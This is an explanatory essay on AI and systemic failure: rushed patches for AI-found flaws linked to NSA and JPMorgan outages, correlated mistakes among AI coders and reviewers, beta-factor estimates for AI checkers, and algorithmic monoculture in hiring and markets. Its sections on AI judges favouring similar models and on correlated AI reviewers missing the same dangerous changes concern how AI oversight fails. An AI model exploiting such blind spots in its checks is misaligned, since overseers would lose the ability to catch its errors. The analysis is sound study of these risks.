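An outage could itself be the shared trigger. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* warns that agents may repeat completed tasks in the first minutes after a service returns. If an agent sends an order just before the connection fails, it may never receive the confirmation and may order again. When thousands of agents do this at once, they create duplicate orders and payments, and a surge of traffic like the retries in Google's example. On 17 November 2026, days after its email outage, Microsoft began releasing Copilot Autopilot, an agent with its own identity that can follow up on recurring work. It is designed to ask for human review before important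 actions.

People can avoid the problem by restoring services more slowly. After Microsoft's outage, the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept its online services closed over the weekend and reopened them one by one after checking them. Companies could do the same with agents by letting them only read records at first, and restoring their permission to buy, pay or delete only after somebody has confirmed which tasks were completed.

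## Rushed fixes for flaws that AI found: the NSA and bank outages of November 2026

AI can contribute to an outage without touching the system that fails. It finds security flaws so quickly that operators rush to patch them, fearing that attackers will find the same flaws with similar tools, and some of the patches break things. In November 2026, officials and bank executives offered this explanation for two outages, one on the NSA's classified network and one at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank. The evidence for it is fairly good in the NSA's case and weak in the bank's.

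### A hundred thousand flaws

VulnCheck, a security research company, counted more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, quotes VulnCheck's Josh Bressers as saying that AI is behind most of what the company sees.

Microsoft's monthly security updates grew even faster. Observer reports that the November 2026 update fixed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier. Lichtenberg gives 1,094 for the 2026 update, and neither source explains the difference. Counts of these updates often differ because some include flaws that Microsoft fixed outside the main release, for example in its web browser. November 2025 was a light month, but even over October and November together, Microsoft fixed 11 or 12 times as many flaws in 2026 as in 2025.

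Attackers are known to have used 1,363 of the year's flaws, or about 1.4 per cent, according to a VulnCheck figure cited in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026). The true number is probably higher, since victims don't always discover how attackers broke in.

Fixing flaws takes far more work than finding them. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in patching flaws that Anthropic's AI model Mythos had exposed.

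### The PHP flaws

The most urgent patches that autumn were for PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. AI-assisted teams at OpenAI and two security companies, Wiz and Calif, found flaws in every version of PHP released in the previous ten years. The flaws became public on 21 October. They could let attackers break into websites and read passwords from a server's memory, according to BolNews' *NSA Classified Network Down, Campus Restricted*.

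On the same day, the FBI, the NSA and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) told organisations to patch immediately. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* adds that the agencies advised anyone who couldn't patch to take the affected systems offline. Many websites, including some government sites, went offline while their operators made repairs.

Patching PHP is riskier than patching a single application because every PHP program on the server depends on it. Restarting the server can also expose older problems. For example, a server may depend on a setting that an engineer changed months ago while it was running and never saved. Restarting the server after a patch loses that setting, and the server fails even if the patch has no fault.

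A call for everyone to patch at once also removes an unplanned safeguard. Organisations normally install a patch on different days, so the first to run into trouble can warn the rest, much as in a staged rollout. If they all install it on the same day, one bad patch could disable thousands of them before anyone can give a warning, as CrowdStrike's file did. This seems the most plausible way for hurried patching to cause a super blunder.

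An Associated Press overview published by KSL describes only limited outages and delays from the PHP work in October, although much of the web needed the patch. But operators soon faced another urgent patch. On 17 November, US authorities urged organisations to fix a flaw in Java, another widely used language. Calif had also found this flaw with the help of AI.

### The NSA's classified network

That Tuesday, NSANet, the internal network that NSA employees use to share classified information, partly stopped working. The NSA called this "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said its most important work was unaffected. It did not mention PHP or AI.

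Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox Business that some systems had not come back up as expected after the PHP patching, and that this was what had happened at the NSA. Multiple unnamed sources gave CBS News the same explanation, and an unnamed source in Matishak's *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026) called Clayton's account correct. Two more told the news site Nextgov that it was generally accurate, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). Some of these people may have been repeating what their superiors told them, but no other explanation has comparable support.

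AI's part in the outage is a little less certain. CBS News links it to the flaws disclosed in October, which AI helped to find, but Matishak reports that nobody had established whether AI or people had found the flaw. Clayton's account adds to the doubt, because he said the PHP update had come about ten days earlier, although the flaws had been public for 27 days. He may have misremembered the date or meant a later patch.

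There is even less evidence that the NSA acted in haste. It described the maintenance as scheduled, and it had almost four weeks to prepare. Freedom Bunker's *Something Is Very Wrong At The NSA* (2026) points out that NSANet is not connected to the internet, so an outside attacker would have struggled to reach the flaw. That should have given the NSA more time for testing than a company with a public website would have. However, an urgent patch can still be installed during scheduled maintenance, and we don't know how much testing the agency skipped, if any.

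The network may also have already been in poor condition. One person told The Record, a security news site, that it had been unstable for weeks. Jennifer Griffin, a Fox News reporter, was suspicious because a former senior official had told her that the internal email system had not failed in five years. On the third day of the trouble, she concluded that either the patch had hit unexpected complications or "something else is at play".

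The more ordinary explanation for the slow recovery is that managers staggered the times at which people arrived for work. Matishak's source said that signing in puts more strain on the network than anything else. If 30,000 people sign in within ten minutes, the system has to handle 50 sign-ins a second. If they do so over five hours, it handles fewer than two a second. Staggering arrivals let the NSA avoid the kind of overload Google had in 2025, when its restarting servers overwhelmed a database.

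Reports differ on how long the outage lasted. Sources told CBS News that the network was running again on Wednesday, while NBC News's sources said it was still down on Thursday. It appeared to be fixed by Friday, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A former senior official described NSANet to CNN as "more of a network of networks", so different parts may have recovered at different times. The same official called the outage "alarming, but likely not crippling", and others pointed out that the government had several backup networks for reaching the president.

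### JPMorgan Chase and the other banks

For about seven hours on the day before the NSA outage, customers of Chase, JPMorgan's retail bank, had trouble signing in, seeing their balances and sending money. Hammer's *JPMorgan-Panne löst Bankenstörung in den USA aus!* (2026) reports that the first complaints came at 11:30 am Eastern time, and Jagran Josh's *US Bank Outage 2026* (2026) reports that transactions were posting normally again by about 6:30 pm.

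JPMorgan blamed "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems", meaning computers on its own sites. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* adds that an FBI official traced the fault to software the bank had released on some of its systems earlier that day. In its statement, the bank did not say whether the release added a feature, fixed an ordinary bug or closed a security flaw, or whether engineers ended the outage by withdrawing it.

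Customers also reported problems at Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Citibank, U.S. Bank, Capital One, Truist and PNC. Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* quotes a JPMorgan spokesman as saying that other banks slowed down only when they were party to a transaction with Chase. U.S. Bank said its own systems were not directly affected. Zelle, a service for sending money between banks, said its network was working, although payments involving Chase could be late.

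This explains the late payments at other banks better than it explains the login failures that some Wells Fargo customers reported. Wells Fargo may have had a small problem of its own. Customers may also have checked their accounts because of the news and taken any delay for an outage. Either way, the reports suggest that one bank had a serious fault, which affected several others.

Several people connected the bank trouble to patches for flaws that AI had found:

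| Who | What they said | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed bank executives and the NSA, in private talks with Congress | Rushed fixes for flaws that AI had found overwhelmed the systems | Three unnamed people who spoke to The Washington Sun |
| A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner | Botched patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages | No published evidence |
| Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary | Security patches may cause "a glitch", like a sore arm after a vaccine | His own remarks on television |
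| Brian Moynihan, chief executive of Bank of America | Real-time patching against AI threats caused the glitches | His own remarks to the press |

Stanciuc (2026) relays the first claim in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* and notes that her publication had not verified it. Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, so his staff may well have heard about the same private talks. If so, the first two claims should count as one. In *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*, Phillips (2026) quotes Bessent as starting his vaccine comparison with "JP Morgan went in", which suggests that he had the bank's outage in mind. Betz (2026) reports Moynihan's comments in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. Moynihan runs a competitor of JPMorgan, and his comments concern the recent banking outages in general.

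Bank executives also have a reason to prefer this explanation, because a bank that broke something while protecting its customers looks better than one that released faulty software. Yet JPMorgan did not publicly blame a security patch. It called the outage an isolated incident caused by a bug, according to RadarOnline's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Defends Bank Resilience After Outages* (2026). That makes a link to security patches harder to accept, although a bank might also prefer not to tell attackers which flaws it is fixing.

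Jonathan Gould, head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the main regulator of large US banks, also called the outage "an isolated incident". He was reassuring people that it had not spread, so we can't infer from his remark what the faulty release was for. The OCC planned a detailed review to check what JPMorgan had told it. Gould appeared before a House committee on 1 December, but FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports no finding from him about the outage.

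### Separate outages can share a cause

On 18 November Clayton told Congress that the month's failures were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had called them "completely unrelated", according to WOKV's *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*. But both men said that organisations were patching more and that patches sometimes disrupt systems.

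These statements are compatible. If four cars crash on different roads on the same night, none of the crashes caused another, but ice may have contributed to all of them. JPMorgan's bug didn't spread to the NSA, but pressure to change systems quickly could have made both failures more likely. Showing this would require evidence that outages were more common than in earlier years and that patches caused a larger share of them. The officials who blamed patching did not offer such a comparison.

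The approach of Black Friday may have added to the pressure. *Is Everything Broken?*, a Rands in Repose post by someone who has run online services, says engineers make many complicated changes in the two or three weeks before Black Friday to prepare for the shopping traffic. The 2026 outages came during those weeks. This rush happens every year, so it can't explain an unusually bad November by itself, but it could explain why several failures came close together. The post also suggests that layoffs justified by AI may have removed people who knew how old systems worked. That would be another indirect role for AI, but the post offers no evidence of it in these outages.

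Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, blamed AI more directly. The full title of his 17 November essay, *Wake up! America’s infrastructure is melting*, adds that AI "appears to be partly responsible". He describes being stuck in Newark for almost 48 hours, partly because of the FAA's ground stop, and cites the outages at Microsoft and United Airlines and a reported cyberattack on the websites of 178 organisations.

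Later findings have weakened some of his examples. Microsoft ruled out AI as a cause of its outage, and on 1 December the FAA blamed a badly configured and installed router, as FedScoop reported. The cyberattack was deliberate, so it is a different problem. But "partly responsible" is a modest claim, and the NSA outage gives it some support.

Greenwood (2026) replied to such suspicions the same day in *AI Probably Didn't Cause the National Ground Stop*, arguing that AI was unlikely to have caused the ground stop directly and that technology companies had themselves to blame for the public's distrust. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, however, said on television that "one guy in the tech industry" had told him AI was to blame, according to The Daily Beast's *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon’s Outage Chaos*. In late November, the Lithuanian news report *Įsilaužta į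 JAV karinių oro pajėgų debesų kompiuterijos sistemą* (tv3.lt) still cited US officials as saying that patches for AI-found problems had probably contributed to the ground stop. The FAA's explanation, published days later, did not involve such patches.

Other writers accept that AI led to the patching but disagree about whether to blame it. The Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* argues that finding the PHP and Java flaws may have prevented something worse. In Obsolete's *Will AI Break the Internet?* (2026), a writer for the Guardian blames the AI industry for building models that find and exploit flaws faster than people can fix them, and wants to freeze development of more advanced ones.

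Cato compares the outages with a world where attackers have these tools and defenders don't use them. Defenders are clearly better off using them in that case. This comparison is more useful to an engineer deciding what to do this week, because attackers already have capable models. Obsolete compares the outages with a world where nobody has the tools, so many of the flaws would have stayed hidden for longer and fewer patches would have been urgent. That comparison is more relevant to a government deciding whether companies should build stronger models.

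By late November, outside experts generally found the patching explanation plausible but unproven. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, was "fairly confident" in it but said there was "no smoking-gun explanation", according to WSB Radio's *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*. Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, wanted a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official account and report by 1 December. Such an independent investigation could resolve much of the uncertainty, especially if it had access to the records of the JPMorgan release.

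### How more fixes raise the risk

Even very safe patches become risky in large numbers. Suppose each fix has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing an outage, and the fixes are independent. The chance of at least one outage from n fixes is then

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

This is about 0.6 per cent for 63 fixes, 10 per cent for the lower count of 1,094, and 12 per cent for 1,235. If hurried testing doubles the risk of each fix, the figure for 1,235 fixes rises to about 22 per cent.

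This calculation is rough, and the real increase in risk is smaller than it suggests. Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update for each product instead of sending out 1,235 separate patches, and an organisation tests and installs each update as a whole. Most organisations also use only some of the products.

But two fixes may also be harmless separately and cause a failure together. An increase from 63 fixes to 1,235 is about 20-fold, but the number of possible pairs grows about 390-fold, from 1,953 to 761,995. Most pairs affect unrelated programs and can't conflict, but nobody can test all the ones that might.

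For a super blunder, it matters more whether organisations' failures are linked, as it does for AI agents that delete databases. If 1,000 hospitals, banks and utilities each face a 12 per cent risk of an outage in a month, the average number of outages is 120 whether or not the failures are linked. Independent failures would be spread over the month, but a shared faulty patch could cause all 120 on the same morning.

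### Patching late or patching untested

Testing a patch before installing it reduces the risk of an outage but leaves the flaw open for longer. The best delay depends on how likely an attack is. In this invented example, an untested patch has a 3 per cent chance of causing a $1 million outage, each day of testing halves that chance, and a break-in would cost $10 million. The table shows the expected cost of waiting at three levels of attack risk.

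| Days of testing | 0.01% chance of a break-in per day | 0.1% per day | 1% per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 | $16,000 | $25,000 | $115,000 |
| 2 | $9,500 | $27,500 | $207,500 |
| 4 | $5,900 | $41,900 | $401,900 |

Of these choices, four days of testing is best when an attack is unlikely, one day is best at the middle level, and patching at once is best when attackers are very active. AI makes the decision harder because it lets attackers exploit flaws faster and increases the number of patches that compete for the same testers.

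VulnCheck's figures suggest that most patches can wait, since attackers are known to have used fewer than one flaw in 70. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes Bressers as writing, "Not all vulnerabilities are created equal." But defenders have to decide which patches can wait before they know which flaws attackers will use. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can study it to find the flaw it fixes. The Associated Press reports that Google has seen hackers use AI for this.

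The Observer column, whose author works with technology executives, recommends risk tiering: ranking systems by how much harm an outage or a break-in would do, and setting patching deadlines accordingly. A bank could then patch an internal reporting tool later and assign its best testers to the payments system. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle how quickly to patch the payments system, where an outage and a break-in would both be disastrous. For such systems, organisations need to make testing and recovery faster. They can install the patch in stages, starting with a few machines, even if they wait only an hour between stages, and keep the old version ready to restore.

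Mullin suggested that companies warn customers before they take systems down for large patches. Warnings wouldn't prevent failures, but a hospital that knows when its email might fail can have staff and paper forms ready, much as organisations did for Y2K.

### Will the surge pass?

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, which promotes online safety, told Forlini that he expects the number of discoveries to peak and then fall as engineers repair the underlying problems in old software. He compares the outages to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is disruptive but better than letting the bridge collapse.

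His argument is reasonable if the stock of old flaws is fixed. Suppose a company's software contains 20,000 flaws and AI tools find a tenth of the remaining ones each month. They would find 2,000 in the first month, 1,800 in the second and fewer than 1,000 in the eighth. Microsoft's count fell from 1,474 in October to either 1,094 or 1,235 in November, but one month's drop isn't enough to establish a trend.

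The stock of flaws to fix may grow, though. A better model can find flaws that earlier ones missed, which would start the process again. Programmers also keep writing new code, increasingly with AI, and patches sometimes introduce new flaws. Clayton told Congress that the rate of patching was still increasing, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, expected security updates to cause more disruption in the coming months. Steinhauer is probably right about old software that people stop changing. But for software in general, the surge will pass only if engineers remove flaws faster than new code adds them and new models uncover them.

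## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Companies now use AI models to write software and to review code written by other models. A second model helps less the more often it misses the same flaws as the first. The two may well miss the same flaws, since AI models learn from much of the same text and code.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Computer scientists faced this question about human programmers in the 1970s, when they proposed N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. Suppose each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000. If they fail independently, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

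Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests on every program and compared its results with those of a reference program they trusted.

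Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, while the published statistics imply that there would have been only about 126 such tests if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of those cases. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Programs from the two universities had some of the same faults, so students hadn't simply picked them up from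 the same teachers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone in the same way.

Knight and Leveson had tested one small problem, mostly with inexperienced programmers, and they did not conclude that N-version programming was useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it.

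### The same experiment with AI programmers

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original missile problem to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if their failures were independent.

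The most common mistake was again geometric. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different programming languages, 81 still failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. A group of three gives a wrong answer only if at least two of its members fail, so all the remaining failures came from the 429 tests that more than one program failed. Just under a third of the possible groups had any failures, and those groups averaged about 416. Voting removed the unusual errors, including those of one program that failed more than 10,000 times, but not the one that many programs shared.

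### How often language models agree on a wrong answer

Most research on shared errors among language models uses exam questions, because they are easy to mark. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, the study measures how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong.

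Each HELM question has three wrong answers, so two models that both answer wrongly would pick the same answer a third of the time by chance. When both were wrong, models picked the same answer 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong answers, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and the models' ratings tended to differ from human ratings in similar ways.

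When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company, had the same basic architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

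These percentages don't measure how often two models are wrong together. Two models that each get 10 per cent of questions wrong might both be wrong on 1 per cent of all questions or on 9 per cent, and in either case they could choose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes account of both. They call it CAPA:

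CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would give the same answer. If two models each get 90 per cent of ten-option questions right, they would agree on about 81.1 per cent by chance, nearly always because both are right. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.811) / (1 − 0.811), or about 0.47. Independent models score zero. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer.

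Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

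Newer models show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each chose correctly 91–93 per cent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where independent errors score 0 and identical ones score 1, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. The researchers convert such a correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

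effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three models, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges built from smaller models made errors that were less correlated, and their votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. These numbers describe how much statistical information the votes contain, so they don't mean that four of the smaller judges could replace all ten.

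Errors in the answer key could explain some of this overlap. If 4 per cent of the key is wrong, three strong models that answer those items correctly will all appear to make the same mistake. Such items would account for about half the recorded errors of a model that scores 92 per cent. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10 per cent of the answers at random and found that the correlation among the ten weaker judges hardly moved. This is less reassuring for strong models, because they make so few real errors that mistakes in the key could account for much of their recorded total.

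Forecasting errors are even harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1–0.3 among people in earlier research. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Surprising events may therefore explain part of the models' correlation, and the human figures come from other research, so the gap between people and models is uncertain.

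### Shared mistakes in code and reviews

Tests on code are more relevant to infrastructure operators. For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 models write programs for 224 competition problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and held majority votes among the rest.

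On average, 88 per cent of single programs were fully correct, and a vote among five raised this to 91 per cent. That gain was 44 per cent of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. The share fell to 24 per cent when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

The overlap was greater on unusual inputs, such as the largest ones a problem permits. This is worrying for infrastructure because an unusual input can trigger a latent defect, as one did at Google in 2025. Programs can also share a mistake without failing in the same way. On one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most had the same underlying flaw. Judged by their failures alone, the programs would have seemed much more diverse than they were.

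Nogueira and colleagues disagree with the earlier studies on one point. They found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, whereas Kim and Goel found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The tasks may explain the difference. In the coding tests, weaker models often shared simple faults that stronger models avoided, such as using a method that was too slow. Nogueira's team also checked their tests against programs written by people, so errors in the answer key probably had less effect. But they left out the largest models, so we don't know whether the pattern holds for the best ones.

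Song (2026) tested reviews directly in *When Does a Second Model Help?* by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from using different models. The evidence is also fairly weak because Song is the only author, the earlier papers of his that this one builds on have not been peer reviewed, and he could not verify some of the records for the same-model reviews.

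A different model helped more in an experiment on locating objects in images. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) reports that when GPT-6.1 pointed to the wrong place, it gave the same wrong point 83 per cent of the time when asked again. The cheapest of the other models gave that wrong point 39 per cent of the time. In a test of how well each method detected errors, asking GPT-6.1 again caught 4 of its 23 errors, and asking the cheapest other model caught 14. The sample is small, and a wrong point in a picture is easier to detect than a missing safeguard in a program. Song's cheapest reviewer did no better than a second look by the original model.

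The models in these experiments answered questions, made forecasts, wrote code or reviewed material, but none controlled a live system. For a shared mistake to cause an outage, several organisations have to use the models for the same job, encounter the same trigger at about the same time and fail to stop the resulting action. Two models that choose the same wrong answer in a history exam might behave differently when a server fails. The experiments show that we shouldn't assume AI models fail independently, but they don't measure how often the models would fail together while running a power grid or a bank.

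### How shared causes weaken three checks

Engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much a shared cause weakens a set of backups. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the development of such methods.

The model divides each component's failures into two parts. A share β has a common cause, and the rest are independent. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a guide from a maker of engineering software, explains that the whole group fails whenever the common cause occurs. If each of n checkers misses a dangerous change with probability p, the chance that all of them miss it is approximately

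βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Suppose three AI checkers each miss 5 per cent of dangerous changes. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same change 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125 per cent, of the time. Now suppose a fifth of each checker's misses have a common cause (β = 0.2), so that all three miss the same 1 per cent of dangerous changes. Each checker's other misses, 4 per cent of changes, are independent and add only 0.0064 per cent to the total that all three miss. Together the checkers therefore miss about 1 per cent, about 80 times as many as if all their misses were independent.

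| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Chance that all three miss | Missed by all three, per 10,000 dangerous changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0125% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.26% | 26 |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 101 |
| 0.56 | 2.8% | 280 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

Even with β at 0.05, the three checkers miss about 20 times as many changes as independent ones would. When β is 0.2, a fourth checker would hardly help, because the common cause would still let through 1 per cent. Halving β to 0.1, or halving the number of changes that every checker misses, would cut the total missed to about 0.5 per cent.

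For rare errors, β is close to the correlation between two checkers' errors, so the row for 0.56 shows what would happen if AI reviewers' errors were as correlated as those of the three judges that Hossain and colleagues tested. The row is an illustration rather than an estimate, because those judges compared pairs of responses and did not review changes to critical systems.

The beta-factor model also oversimplifies by assuming that a common cause makes every checker fail. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, about 70 per cent of the shared failures involved only two or three of the 27 programs. If AI checkers behave similarly, the model overestimates the chance that a large group will fail together.

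Testing can reveal a large shared cause of errors but can hardly prove that checkers fail independently. If three checkers were independent, a company would need to test them on about 8,000 dangerous changes to see one that all three missed. A company that tests 300 dangerous changes and finds none that all three missed can rule out a joint miss rate much above 1 per cent, but not one of 0.5 per cent, which is 40 times the rate expected if the checkers were independent. Butler and Finelli similarly argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

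Operators could also use checks that are not AI models, such as a fixed limit on how many servers an agent may delete in an hour. The limit doesn't depend on understanding the request, so it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as a language model. It works only if it can stop the agent, and Knight Capital's limit could not stop its trading software.

### One good model or several weaker ones

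There is a good case for everyone using the same model if it is clearly the best. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, the most reliable pair of models got 97 per cent of the problems right in majority votes, but the best single model got 98 per cent. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues found that adding eight other models to GPT, Claude and Grok provided more independent information but reduced the accuracy of majority votes from 93.3 to 91.5 per cent.

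A widely used model gets more testing, and its developer can fix a fault once for everybody. If ten companies each build their own model, each has to find and fix its own faults, and some will do it badly. The drawback of a shared model is that one fault can affect more systems at once, as happened with the component that CrowdStrike's customers shared.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals can either all use one model that has a 1 per cent chance of a disabling fault each year, or split among ten weaker models that each have a 3 per cent chance. The single model would disable ten hospitals a year on average, and the ten models would disable 30. But if the weaker models fail independently, there is practically no chance that all the hospitals will lose service at once.

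If a fifth of each weaker model's faults have a common cause, the chance that all 1,000 hospitals fail together is 0.6 per cent a year, still below the 1 per cent for the single model. If the share is above one third, the ten models are more likely than the single model to disable every hospital at once, as well as causing more ordinary failures. They are worse only because the extra models are weaker. Ten models that were each as good as the best would cause no more failures on average, and would be less likely to disable every hospital at once unless they shared every fault.

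Using different models is therefore most useful when they are similarly good and share few faults. These two conditions may conflict, since accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes on the exams, although the coding results suggest the opposite.

Individual organisations may choose the same AI model even when diversity would be better for society. Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan developed the theory in 2021, using hiring as an example, and Kim and colleagues cite their argument that monoculture can harm the firms that take part in it.

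Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. A shared algorithm ranks the good applicant first 65 per cent of the time, while each firm's own judgement does so 55 per cent of the time. Otherwise, either method is equally likely to rank the good applicant second or third.

One of the two firms hires the good applicant 82.5 per cent of the time if both use the algorithm, and about 84.8 per cent of the time if both use their own judgement. The algorithm is more accurate, but if the first firm uses it and passes over the good applicant, a second firm using the same mistaken ranking has only an even chance of choosing that person. With its own judgement, the second firm would have about a two in three chance. Yet each firm improves its own prospects by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both use it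 and the good applicant is less likely to be hired.

Kim and colleagues simulated a larger market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If the firms had chosen applicants independently at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got no interviews. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so these rejections may not all be errors. But using different models didn't make the firms' decisions independent.

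The same incentives apply to a hospital choosing software or a bank choosing a trading program. The buyer benefits from the most accurate model, but if every buyer's system fails at once, much of the harm falls on other people. A hospital has little reason to care which model nearby hospitals use until its own system fails and it needs to send them its patients.

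## AI in markets and banking: simultaneous selling and faster bank runs

AI could disrupt finance even if every program works as its designers intended. Trading programs that use similar models could all sell at once, and AI agents that manage people's savings could empty a bank within minutes. Nobody has reported either event yet, so the evidence comes from experiments, older crises and surveys of how financial firms use AI.

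Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described both dangers in Milan on 16 November 2026, the day of the JPMorgan outage (*Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, 2026). He noted that it was his fourth speech entirely about AI in a year. The views were his own, not the Federal Reserve's.

### How similar traders sell together

A market absorbs bad news easily when traders disagree about it. Suppose 100 traders of equal size hear the same news, and 55 sell while 45 buy. The price has to fall only far enough to attract buyers for the extra ten sellers' shares. If 80 of the traders follow the same AI model's recommendation to sell and the other 20 buy, the price has to fall far enough to attract buyers for 60 traders' shares, six times as many.

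EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports Barr's version of this concern, which is that traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways, and a flaw in those models, or false data fed to them, could then disrupt the whole market. Only the flaw and the false data involve an error, because prices ought to fall when the news really is bad.

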